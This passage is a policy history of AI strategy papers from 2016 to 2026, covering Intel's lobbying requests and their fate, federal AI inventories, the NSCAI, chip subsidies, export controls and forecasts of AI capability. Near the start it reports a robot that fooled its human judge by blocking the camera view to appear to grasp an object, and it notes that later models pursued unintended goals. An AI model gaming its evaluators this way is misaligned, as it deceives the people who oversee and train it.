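These writers could all draw on earlier work on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had been available since June 2016. A draft on ethical design from the IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, was open for comment until March 2017 and had a section on the safety of general AI and superintelligence. So a professional body with many industry members was able to discuss the subject publicly.

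In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which offered a partial remedy for badly chosen objectives. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behavior and asked which was better, so no one had to write an objective. The system learned to predict these choices and then trained itself to earn approval. With less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code. OpenAI also reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the person judging it by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

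*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* followed in February 2018. Its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI and several think tanks, and included the two CSER researchers who advised the European group. They looked about five years ahead and warned of automated fraud, drone attacks and convincing fake video. They wanted researchers to consider misuse before publishing.

On February 14, 2019, three days after President Trump's executive order on AI, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It wrote passable articles, and without special training it could also answer questions about a text or summarize one, though not well. OpenAI withheld the largest version until November because it feared that people would use it for fake news and impersonation. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and GPT-2 did little damage. But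 a company had now treated the release of a trained model as a safety decision. Intel's plan, the final European guidelines, the federal update and the Russian strategy all came out afterwards, yet none includes a recommendation on when to withhold a model. Google had published its own questions on the subject in January: how easily a technology could be adapted to harmful use, whether other people were close to building it, and whether anyone could detect the abuse.

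GPT-2 also suggested a kind of system that the documents had missed. They discussed wrong goals in narrow AI, such as a robot with one job, or in a general AI that rewrites itself. A general-purpose model is neither, and it can pursue a goal nobody intended without redesigning itself, as developers found from 2023 onward. In early 2019 GPT-2 was at most a hint of this, and it would be unfair to expect a trade association to have seen it.

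### Why safety got so little

Incentives explain part of this. Axios reported in 2017 that ITI's members hoped their principles would win over critics in Washington and show that companies could police themselves. Companies with that aim have reason to mention safety and to avoid enforceable duties, and ITI's clause on human control fits both motives. But incentives don't explain why officials, who had nothing to sell, reprinted a paragraph on long-term safety in 2019 without listing a program for it, or why two academics wanted the European section removed.

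Short planning horizons explain less of what was left out about AI safety than one might expect. Intel and ITI were asking for measures that could produce results within a few years, so a problem expected in 2040 did not fit on their lists. But the federal drafters recommended long-term research into general AI, on the grounds that deep learning had taken more than 30 years to produce results. They did not make the same argument for research on controlling general AI.

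Deference to expert opinion better explains the nearly empty column on general AI. Most researchers thought general AI was decades away, and most of the writers believed them. That deference can't excuse leaving out the problem of wrong goals in ordinary systems, because no expert thought those systems were decades away, and the cleaning robot could have been on sale the following year.

Many writers also took the ethics of AI to mean bias and privacy, which have an entry in every row of the table. They had good reasons, since those harms had identifiable victims and lawyers already had statutes to use against them. It is also easier to write recommendations about problems that people know how to work on. Google's 2019 paper describes four kinds of tool the company had built to detect or reduce unfair bias, but Google had no similar range of products for finding out whether a system had the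 wrong objective.

The best defense of the omission is that nobody could have written a useful rule. In 2019 no regulator could have tested a system for misalignment, because researchers had no reliable test. A law requiring "aligned" AI would have been meaningless, or it would have rewarded companies for filling in forms, as Google's certificates might have done. The White House had also argued in 2016 that work on present-day safety was the best preparation for general AI, but researchers had not settled whether this was true. *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a report on workshops held by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, asked whether near-term work lays the foundations for controlling general AI or whether advanced systems pose challenges "of a totally different order."

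The defense is convincing about rules, but it doesn't explain the lack of research money. Solutions to attacks on AI were also elusive, by the government's own account, yet two agencies started three programs to work on them within about three months. Research on wrong objectives was at a similar stage, with a list of open problems and, since 2017, a promising method with a known flaw. That was a good time to fund more research. The method later became a standard part of training chatbots and still had the flaw.

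No one in Brussels was proposing a rule on general AI either. The section that the European experts cut had recommended only keeping such risks in mind and putting some resources into understanding them.

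## 2019 to 2026: which American recommendations were adopted

Intel's paper of March 2019 contains 27 requests, more than any other American company made in these years, and the government has had more than seven years to act on them. In the table, "adopted" means enacted, ordered or funded, whether or not Intel influenced the decision. "Partly adopted" covers requests that officials met only in part, or met formally but with little funding. "Reversed" means the government ended up doing the opposite.

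| Intel's request | Outcome | Law, order or budget line |
|---|---|---|
| More federal money for AI research | Partly adopted | National AI Initiative Act, January 2021; $1.8 billion civilian request for 2023 |
| A study of where to spend it | Partly adopted | Federal research plan, updated June 2019 and May 2023, without a separate study |
| Government purchase and use of AI | Adopted | Executive order and AI in Government Act, December 2020; purchasing memo, April 2025 |
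| Safeguards for sensitive government uses | Partly adopted | Budget-office memo, March 2024; replacement, April 2025 |
| Narrow export controls | Reversed | Commerce Department rules, October 2022, wider in 2023 and 2024 |
| Ethical guidelines for the government's AI | Adopted | Pentagon principles, February 2020; executive order, December 2020 |
| Help for private adoption of AI | Partly adopted | New strategy on partnerships, June 2019; AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
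| Public education about AI | Partly adopted | Executive order on AI in schools, April 2025 |
| International cooperation and standards | Partly adopted | OECD principles, May 2019; standards work under the Initiative Act |
| School curricula built on critical thinking | Not adopted | None; states and school districts set curricula |
| Scholarships in AI subjects | Partly adopted | Scholarship program in the CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 |
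| Scholarships aimed at women and minorities | Reversed | Orders against diversity programs, January 2025 |
| Retraining through community colleges | Partly adopted | Labor Department grants from January 2021, not specific to AI |
| Support for the National Security Commission on AI | Adopted | Commission worked until October 2021 |
| A study of AI's effect on jobs | Adopted | Initiative Act, January 2021; National Academies report, November 2024 |
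| Benefits for workers whom AI displaces | Not adopted | None; a similar program for trade lapsed in July 2022 |
| Larger grants to states for cash and food aid | Reversed | Cuts to food aid, July 2025 |
| A study of national service | Not adopted | None |
| A federal privacy law | Not adopted | House bills failed in 2022 and 2024 |
| Government data in machine-readable form | Adopted | OPEN Government Data Act, January 2019, before Intel's paper |
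| Incentives to share data, and no tariffs on it | Partly adopted | Trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, July 2020; no tax incentive |
| Common formats and shared datasets | Partly adopted | Pilot of a national research resource, January 2024 |
| Research on training AI without exposing records | Adopted | Prize contest with Britain, 2022 to 2023; national strategy, March 2023 |
| Anti-discrimination law for digital platforms | Not adopted | None; an April 2025 order narrowed enforcement of existing law |
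| Caution on new rules; regulate uses, not algorithms | Adopted | Budget-office memo, November 2020; executive order, January 2025 |
| A review of laws that block automation | Partly adopted | The same memo; rule on cars without manual controls, March 2022 |
| Protection of source code from government demands | Partly adopted | Trade agreement, July 2020; American negotiators dropped the position at the WTO in October 2023 |

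The government adopted 19 of Intel's 27 requests at least in part, seven of them in full. Of those seven, only the government's own use of AI is likely to have cost much. The nine requests on jobs and welfare were the most generous on the list, but the government fully adopted only two of them, a commission and a study. A stricter assessment could also lower the ratings of several requests. The community college grants, for example, would have been much the same without machine learning.

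### Research money and computing power

Intel complained that the February 2019 executive order earmarked no funding. Congress partly addressed this with the National AI Initiative Act, which it attached to the annual defense bill. The bill became law on January 1, 2021, when the Senate completed an override of President Trump's veto, which he had issued for reasons unrelated to AI.

Congress created an AI office in the White House, an advisory committee with outside members, and a network of research institutes to be funded by the National Science Foundation. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements, including these four.

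The Act authorized about $6.3 billion over five years, most of it for the National Science Foundation. An authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress provides the money later in separate spending bills. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorized nearly $16 billion for the whole foundation for 2024, but Congress gave it about $9 billion.

The president's budget for 2023 requested $1.8 billion for AI research outside defense, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If Congress granted it, this was an increase, even after inflation, from the roughly $1.1 billion civilian agencies had in 2020. Intel had not named a sum, so it is impossible to say whether this was as much as it wanted.

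In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended doubling the civilian AI research budget every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That would have meant $4 billion in 2023, more than twice the $1.8 billion actually requested. Three years after the recommendation, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still urged Congress to reach $32 billion "as soon as possible." The budget could have grown well beyond $1.8 billion, but the $32 billion target was probably too high. Universities can't find and supervise enough good researchers to double their work four years in a row, and much of the money would have gone to projects that reviewers had rejected the year before.

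Public computing power got further than many company proposals, although no company had asked for it in its paper. Two Stanford professors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, campaigned for a national research cloud, and the commission took up the idea in 2020. Congress set up a task force through the Initiative Act. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, but Congress didn't provide the money.

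The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024. Researchers could apply for time on federal supercomputers and commercial clouds. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million. These gifts let universities run large experiments they could not otherwise have afforded. They also got young researchers used to the donors' products and let Congress put off paying for a public facility. The Trump administration backed the resource in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

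### The government as a customer

Three successive administrations adopted most of what Intel wanted on government use of AI. In December 2020 President Trump ordered civilian agencies to follow principles for trustworthy AI and publish lists of their AI uses, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month. President Biden's order of October 2023 added more than 100 requirements. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to manage the risks of AI systems that affect people's rights or safety.

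Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But the budget office's new memos kept the chief AI officers, the purchasing reforms and the inventories of AI uses, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes.

The inventories have grown quickly. Agencies listed roughly 700 AI uses in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024, according to the trade news site FedScoop, and the budget office counted 3,611 for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 increase at 105 percent and Brookings puts it at 69 percent, apparently because they used different totals for 2024. GovExec used 1,757, while Brookings' percentage fits FedScoop's 2,133.

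The smaller rise is probably more accurate, and part of it comes from clearer instructions about what to report. The term "use" also covers projects that are not fully deployed. Among the uses whose stage agencies disclosed in 2025, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or had not reached the pilot stage.

The government has been better at issuing AI requirements than at carrying them out. In the autumn of 2022, legal scholars searched public records for evidence that it had carried out 45 requirements from the AI in Government Act and the two Trump orders of 2019 and 2020. They found it for fewer than 40 percent. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, though that was not possible for the several requirements that called for publication.

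A year later GAO found that 10 of 23 large civilian agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Of the 20 agencies with inventories, 15 had left out information or gotten it wrong, and two had listed software that was not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations and later reported that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* covers 266 agencies up to October 2024, when they had to appoint chief AI officers and publish compliance plans. By then, agencies were disclosing much more than they had under the earlier requirements.

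The record on safeguards is worse. In 2025 agencies classed 445 uses of AI as high-impact, meaning that AI is the principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies were supposed to describe how they tested and monitored these systems and how people could appeal. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information. Part of the gap is excusable, because the budget office had given agencies until April 2026 to put the safeguards themselves in place. But agencies knew which systems they were running, and describing the tests on a system already in use should not take a year.

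Agencies can also easily avoid the definition. Between 2024 and 2025 they removed 32 uses from the most sensitive category. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency said AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be formally true whenever an employee signs off, but an agent with hundreds of reports to read will mostly see the ones the software ranks highest.

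Agencies also lack people who could check these systems. Brookings found that just over 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mention AI skills. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully operational AI uses whose origin agencies disclosed, so Intel's industry benefited from this recommendation. In April 2026 GAO advised four agencies, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, to require their staff to record what they learned from buying AI, which suggests that the agencies were not learning from their purchases.

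The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The office responsible for their safe and lawful use had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense also changed the meaning of "responsible AI" to include choosing models whose makers don't restrict lawful military uses, a criterion absent from the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles.

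### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in the defense act of August 2018. The administration and committee leaders in Congress would choose its members, up to 15 in all (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2018). Lawmakers asked for advice on ethics and the risks of military AI, as well as American competitiveness.

NSCAI's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The members listed in its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* include Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The other ten included academics, former officials and investors, so company executives were a minority. But all four companies sold cloud computing, and in December 2022 they shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. People from companies that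 sold computing to the government therefore helped advise it on how much AI to use, though this doesn't show that anyone gave dishonest advice.

The commission was also slow to open its work to the public. After the civil-liberties group EPIC sued, a federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to release records and in June 2020 that it had to hold open meetings.

The final report came out on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote, according to the commission's press release on Datanami. Besides the $32 billion, the commission wanted intelligence agencies to automate many tasks by 2030, and it called for a corps of part-time or short-term technologists and a new academy to train civil servants in digital skills, as reported in VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) describes a proposal that Congress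 require risk reports and impact assessments from agencies such as the FBI. The missing safeguard information in the 2025 inventories suggests that this proposal made little progress.

The commission disbanded that October, having produced five reports. By its own count, the defense act for 2021 included more than 19 of its recommendations (Leishman 2021, *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*). The right total for comparison is harder to establish. Members approved 35 recommendations in one round (Defense Daily, *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*) and 71 in another (MeriTalk, *NSCAI Approves 71 Recommendations to Boost U.S. AI Strategy*). Nineteen is about 18 percent of the 106 approved in those two rounds alone.

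That figure is rough because it leaves out the commission's other proposals, which would lower the share, and anything Congress enacted after 2021, which would raise it. Some recommendations were for agencies, which could act without a new law. The commission also had good reason to count generously. Even so, getting nearly a fifth of a long list into law within a few months is a much better record than Intel's or ITI's.

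The commission had an advantage over trade associations because Congress had created it in a defense act and expected to put its advice in the next one. The defense bill passes every year, while most other technology bills never reach a vote. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through the defense bill. ETO, a technology data project at Georgetown University, counted 37 sections on AI in the version signed in December 2025.

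Congress used annual defense authorization acts to pass the National AI Initiative Act, create the National Security Commission on AI, and require federal agencies to inventory their AI uses. This route was open to proposals that lawmakers could describe as helping national security, but not to a privacy law or a benefit for laid-off clerks.

### Chips: what the firms asked for and what they got

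Intel's 2019 paper did not mention chip factories, but they soon became the company's main lobbying priority in Washington. In the spring of 2020, with the pandemic interrupting supplies from Asia, Intel's chief executive, Bob Swan, offered to build a factory in partnership with the Pentagon. The Semiconductor Industry Association began to lobby for subsidies. In a September study with the Boston Consulting Group, it claimed that $50 billion in federal incentives would lead to 19 new American factories within ten years. It also put the American share of world chip manufacturing at 12 percent, down from 37 percent in 1990, and politicians of both parties repeated those numbers for the next two years.

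Congress authorized a chip subsidy program in the same defense act that contained the Initiative Act, but again without money. A chip shortage in 2021 stopped car production lines, which made the subject easier to explain to voters. In June 2022, with the funding bill stuck, Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for a $20 billion site in Ohio. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act that August, giving the firms roughly what they had requested, with $39 billion for chip factories and a 25 percent tax credit.

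The results for Intel were poor at first. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded it up to $7.86 billion, the largest grant to any company. But Intel lost almost $19 billion that year, pushed out its chief executive and later delayed the opening of the Ohio site from 2025 to 2030 or after.

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of Intel's unpaid federal funding into shares. The government paid $8.9 billion, using $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips, for 9.9 percent of Intel at $20.47 a share. It also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants or take a share of profits. The deal made the government the largest shareholder in Intel, which had asked Washington in 2019 to be careful about intervening.

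This may benefit taxpayers, who would have received factories but no shares under the original grant, and the stock had risen by more than half by the end of 2025. But it may hurt competition, because the government owns part of one chipmaker while writing rules for its rivals and buying chips from several of them.

The Act as a whole has done better than its best-known recipient. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which received up to $6.6 billion, began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024.

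Intel had wanted export controls kept narrow, but the government broadened them. On October 7, 2022, two months after the subsidies became law, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. After Nvidia designed slower versions that complied with the limits, the department tightened them in October 2023. Between the two rounds of restrictions, the chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm had gone to Washington to argue against further limits, and the industry association had publicly asked for a pause. In May 2024 the department withdrew Intel's license to sell laptop chips to the Chinese company Huawei, when China provided more than a quarter of Intel's revenue.

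US export controls on AI chips have since become less predictable. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply. In April the Trump administration had also stopped Nvidia from selling China its H20, a chip built to satisfy the earlier rules, but it later let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

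That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. The Commerce Department formalized this in a January 2026 rule that provided for case-by-case licenses, limited volume and required testing in the United States. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. In the same months Congress added restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies to the defense bill.

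A license that costs a quarter of the revenue is not the narrow control Intel recommended, though the chipmakers prefer it to a ban. It is also hard to judge from the reversal whether the firms were right. Chips determine who can train the most capable models, which hardly any company paper said in 2019. Officials who came to believe this had a reason for broad controls that Intel's list of safeguards did not address. But the controls also cost American firms sales and gave Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from Huawei, as the firms had predicted.

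### Privacy, displaced workers and national service

In July 2022, Congress came closest to passing the privacy law that Intel and ITI wanted, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited what companies could do with personal data, much as Intel had proposed, and overridden most state privacy laws, as ITI had proposed. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, objected that it would weaken California's protections, and the bill never reached a floor vote.

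A second attempt ended in June 2024, when the same committee canceled a session on it at the last minute. About 20 states have since passed their own laws, so companies now face the patchwork that ITI feared. With these laws in place, companies would gain more from a federal override and states would lose more, so a deal may be harder to reach than it was in 2019.

Privacy protections inside the government are also weak. GAO reported in 2026 that the Office of Management and Budget's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that an expert panel had identified in federal use of AI. Intel had expected a privacy law to make people more willing to share data, but the government expanded its own use of AI without such a law.

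Intel's proposals for displaced workers made almost no progress. Congress has never enacted a benefit for people who lose jobs to AI. The nearest existing model, Trade Adjustment Assistance, supported workers displaced by imports, but it stopped taking new cases in July 2022 after lawmakers failed to renew it. The main cash grant to states, which Intel wanted to enlarge, has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996, so inflation has eroded much of its value. In July 2025 Congress cut food aid by about $187 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

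Intel wanted studies first and support for workers ready if the studies justified it. It did not base this recommendation on a forecast of mass unemployment. The government paid for the main study, by the National Academies, but did not prepare the support. Whether workers needed that support depends on how many jobs AI has eliminated so far, which has to be judged from labor market data.

National service had one serious chance of adoption, but neither that effort nor the later cuts to service programs were about automation. In 2021 the Biden administration asked Congress for a climate corps modeled, like Intel's proposal, on a New Deal program. Congress dropped it from the climate law of 2022. Biden used existing funds to start a smaller version, which ended in January 2025. That April the Trump administration canceled almost $400 million in grants from AmeriCorps, the main federal service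 agency.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The eighth strategy in the 2019 federal research plan, on partnerships with industry, looks like a clear win for companies. The National Science & Technology Council said it had received a call for such a strategy. In the replies that NSCAI staff summarized, Anduril, a new defense company, wanted commercial technology firms to have a more prominent role, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted the government to lead large joint projects.

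Officials left out several other proposals. The Niskanen Center also proposed an eighth strategy, but on legal barriers to AI. OpenAI asked the government to put safety research first, and EPIC wanted a duty to shut down any system that people could no longer control. Officials chose partnerships over these alternatives, and the number of replies in favor may have helped.

However, the National Science & Technology Council also listed partnerships that agencies were already running. The Pentagon had a unit that gave quick pilot contracts to commercial firms. The Department of Homeland Security had a similar program for start-ups, and the National Science Foundation was paying for research jointly with the Partnership on AI, a group founded by technology companies. These would have continued without the consultation. The replies probably changed the plan's list of strategies and little else,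 since officials attached no money to the new eighth strategy. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had suggested naming a lead agency for every goal and having the budget office check each agency's spending against the plan. The new strategy might have mattered more if officials had taken that advice.

Trump signed the OPEN Government Data Act on January 14, 2019, two months before Intel published its paper recommending open government data, so the recommendation changed nothing. Intel itself wrote that the government was already "leading by example." Technology companies had lobbied for earlier versions of the bill, so the industry can claim some credit for the law. The law itself changed little at first, and the budget office took until January 2025 to issue the detailed guidance that agencies needed to carry it out.

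Industry made the most difference on chip subsidies. Some kind of program was likely even without the lobbying, because chips were scarce, most advanced ones came from Taiwan, and both parties worried about China. The Pentagon might have paid for one or two secure factories. Congress passed a far larger program that was open to commercial and foreign firms and cost close to the figure in the industry's own study. Lawmakers were very unlikely to have arrived at that on their own.

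The same companies lobbied the same officials against export controls and lost. For two years they had told Washington that chips were vital to national security, which supported restricting chip sales to China as strongly as it supported subsidies.

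## 2016 to 2026: forecasts of what AI could do, compared with results

AI strategies written between 2016 and 2020 forecast separate tools, each trained for one job on its own data, with general AI a long way off. Few therefore treated computing power as decisive.

In a typical account from 2017, Intel described narrow AI, such as household cleaning robots and fraud detection, as already commonplace and wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before general AI. It also told governments that "AI does not exist without data." A year earlier, the National Science and Technology Council had written that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI. In a footnote, it explained that each application seemed to need its own methods, which made it "infeasible" to turn one narrow system into a general one.

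This was a fair description of AI in 2016. A company that wanted software to translate contracts and label photographs had to build two systems and collect a set of training examples for each. But officials and companies used the description as a guide to the next few decades, and it stopped being accurate in about four years.

### The signs researchers told officials to watch for

During the 2016 workshops, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI might be getting close. The researchers gave three kinds of answer, which the council published with examples.

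| Sign | The council's example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning | Software did this from 2020, with GPT-3; no robot has |
| One method does work that used to need several | None | Transformers took over translation from 2017, and spread to images and protein structure by 2020 |
| Transfer learning: what a model learns from one task helps it with others | Training on English to Spanish helps with Chinese to French, or with Russian poetry | Partly met in November 2016, and broadly met by 2020 |

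Transfer learning began to appear about five weeks after the council published its report, when Google researchers described a system that could translate from Japanese to Korean without any examples of that pair in its training data.

The researchers had offered these signs as rival theories of how general AI might come about, but one development produced all of them, which is probably why they appeared so close together. The researchers were much better at identifying the signs than the council was at estimating when general AI would arrive. The council also recommended that officials keep the list of milestones up to date, but the 2019 research plan kept the 2016 wording on general AI.

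Nobody has built the housecleaning robot that the council chose as a sign of broad ability, though AI has since gained broad ability without it. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, showed a machine slowly folding laundry in 2024, but no robot on sale does the full range of household chores as well as a person.

### How one method took over

Before 2017, language networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time, carrying a running summary forward. Each step had to wait for the previous one, so extra chips didn't help much. The summary also tended to lose words from early in a long sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (June 2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, a network that avoids the wait by comparing every word with every other word at the same time. It learns how much weight to give each comparison. In a sentence about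 a bank beside a river, "river" gets a large weight in determining the meaning of "bank". The team built the transformer for translation, but it works on anything that can be split into a sequence of pieces, including images and proteins.

OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word of ordinary text. This task needs no human labels, because the next word is already in the text. Models also learn a surprising amount from it, because to predict the next word of a recipe, a legal brief and a computer program, a model has to learn something about cooking, law and programming.

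In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured what greater size would buy, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten to the power of −0.05 is about 0.89, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent. This seemingly small improvement was predictable, so a company could estimate how well a model a hundred times larger would predict text before paying to train it. The curve didn't show which new abilities would come with the lower loss.

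OpenAI described GPT-3 that May. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user could type two or three examples of a task, such as correcting grammar or answering trivia questions, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern correctly without further training. This was close to what the council had called infeasible. OpenAI then used human ratings to train such models to follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

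From 2024, developers also trained models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. An agent is a model of this kind running in a loop. It takes an action, such as editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, rates agents by the longest software task they can reliably finish, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached just over three hours at an 80 percent success rate in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

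Agents have also improved quickly at tasks that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

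### Why open government data mattered less than expected

The advice on data made sense if AI was going to consist of separate tools, each needing its own labeled examples. In that case, a government could help a great deal by releasing its medical, transport and weather records.

Training models to predict the next word removed most of the need for labeled data. About 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and nearly all the rest came from books and other websites. Anyone could download the archive, but very few organizations could afford the chips to train a model of GPT-3's size.

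Better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to get the same result. In May 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that matching the best image-recognition network of 2012 took 44 times less computing power than it had that year. In 2016 the council had correctly credited recent progress to big data, better algorithms and more powerful computers, but of the three it recommended opening up only the data.

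Data still mattered. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model Chinchilla, trained on more than four times as much text, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size. But developers needed more text from the web and books, and government spreadsheets would have made little difference. The demand for such text is partly why Britain's proposals on text mining were so contested.

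It is hard to say how much each input contributed to AI progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents rated cheaper computing the most important, and researchers' effort and better algorithms the least. But the differences were fairly small, and so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that the survey team suspected some had misunderstood the question. By contrast, Kaplan, now the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms had dominated recent gains, though he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

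Open public data made a large difference in science. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public archive of structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It trained GraphCast, a weather model, on records that Europe's weather center had compiled. Both are narrow AI, for which Intel's advice was good, but Intel wrongly assumed that all important AI would be narrow.

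### Mathematics before laundry

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, conducted in May and June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops. The researchers were asked when AI would be able to do various tasks. The table shows the year by which their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each one.

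| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019: a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not yet |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Driverless trucks on a few routes in Texas since 2025 |
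| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | 2026, though people still chose most of the problems |

The researchers were right about poker, and their dates for programming and essays were only a few years too late. But they expected AI to be able to do laundry three decades before it could compete in the Putnam mathematics competition, and the reverse order occurred. Most of them seem to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned against this in the 1980s, observing that it is easier to make machines pass intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a one-year-old.

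Mathematics and programming suit the new methods unusually well because the web holds a vast amount of both, a computer can often check the answer, and a wrong attempt has almost no consequences. A laundry robot has no comparable collection of recorded movements to learn from, and outside a simulation it can practice only as fast as it can move.

Self-driving cars have the same problem, but their mistakes can kill. A programmer can discard bad code, but a car that handles 99 out of 100 junctions correctly is useless as a taxi. In August 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service by 2021, and it didn't come close. Google's self-driving car project, whose test cars X had described to the White House, became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and provided about 14 million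 rides in 2025, still a tiny share of American car journeys.

Governments had prepared mostly for self-driving cars and other machines that arrived late. The council devoted a case study and several recommendations to self-driving cars, drones and air traffic, and Intel asked governments to designate cities as test sites for the cars. Nobody wrote a similar plan for software that can write essays and programs, which reached the public first.

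Almost everyone greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics, even quite recently. The researchers whom Grace and Stewart's team surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected this in about 2054. A year later, the expert panel behind *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040.

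In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

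### Whether general AI by 2036 is still "very unlikely"

The 20-year forecast in the council's covering letter has until October 2036 to run.

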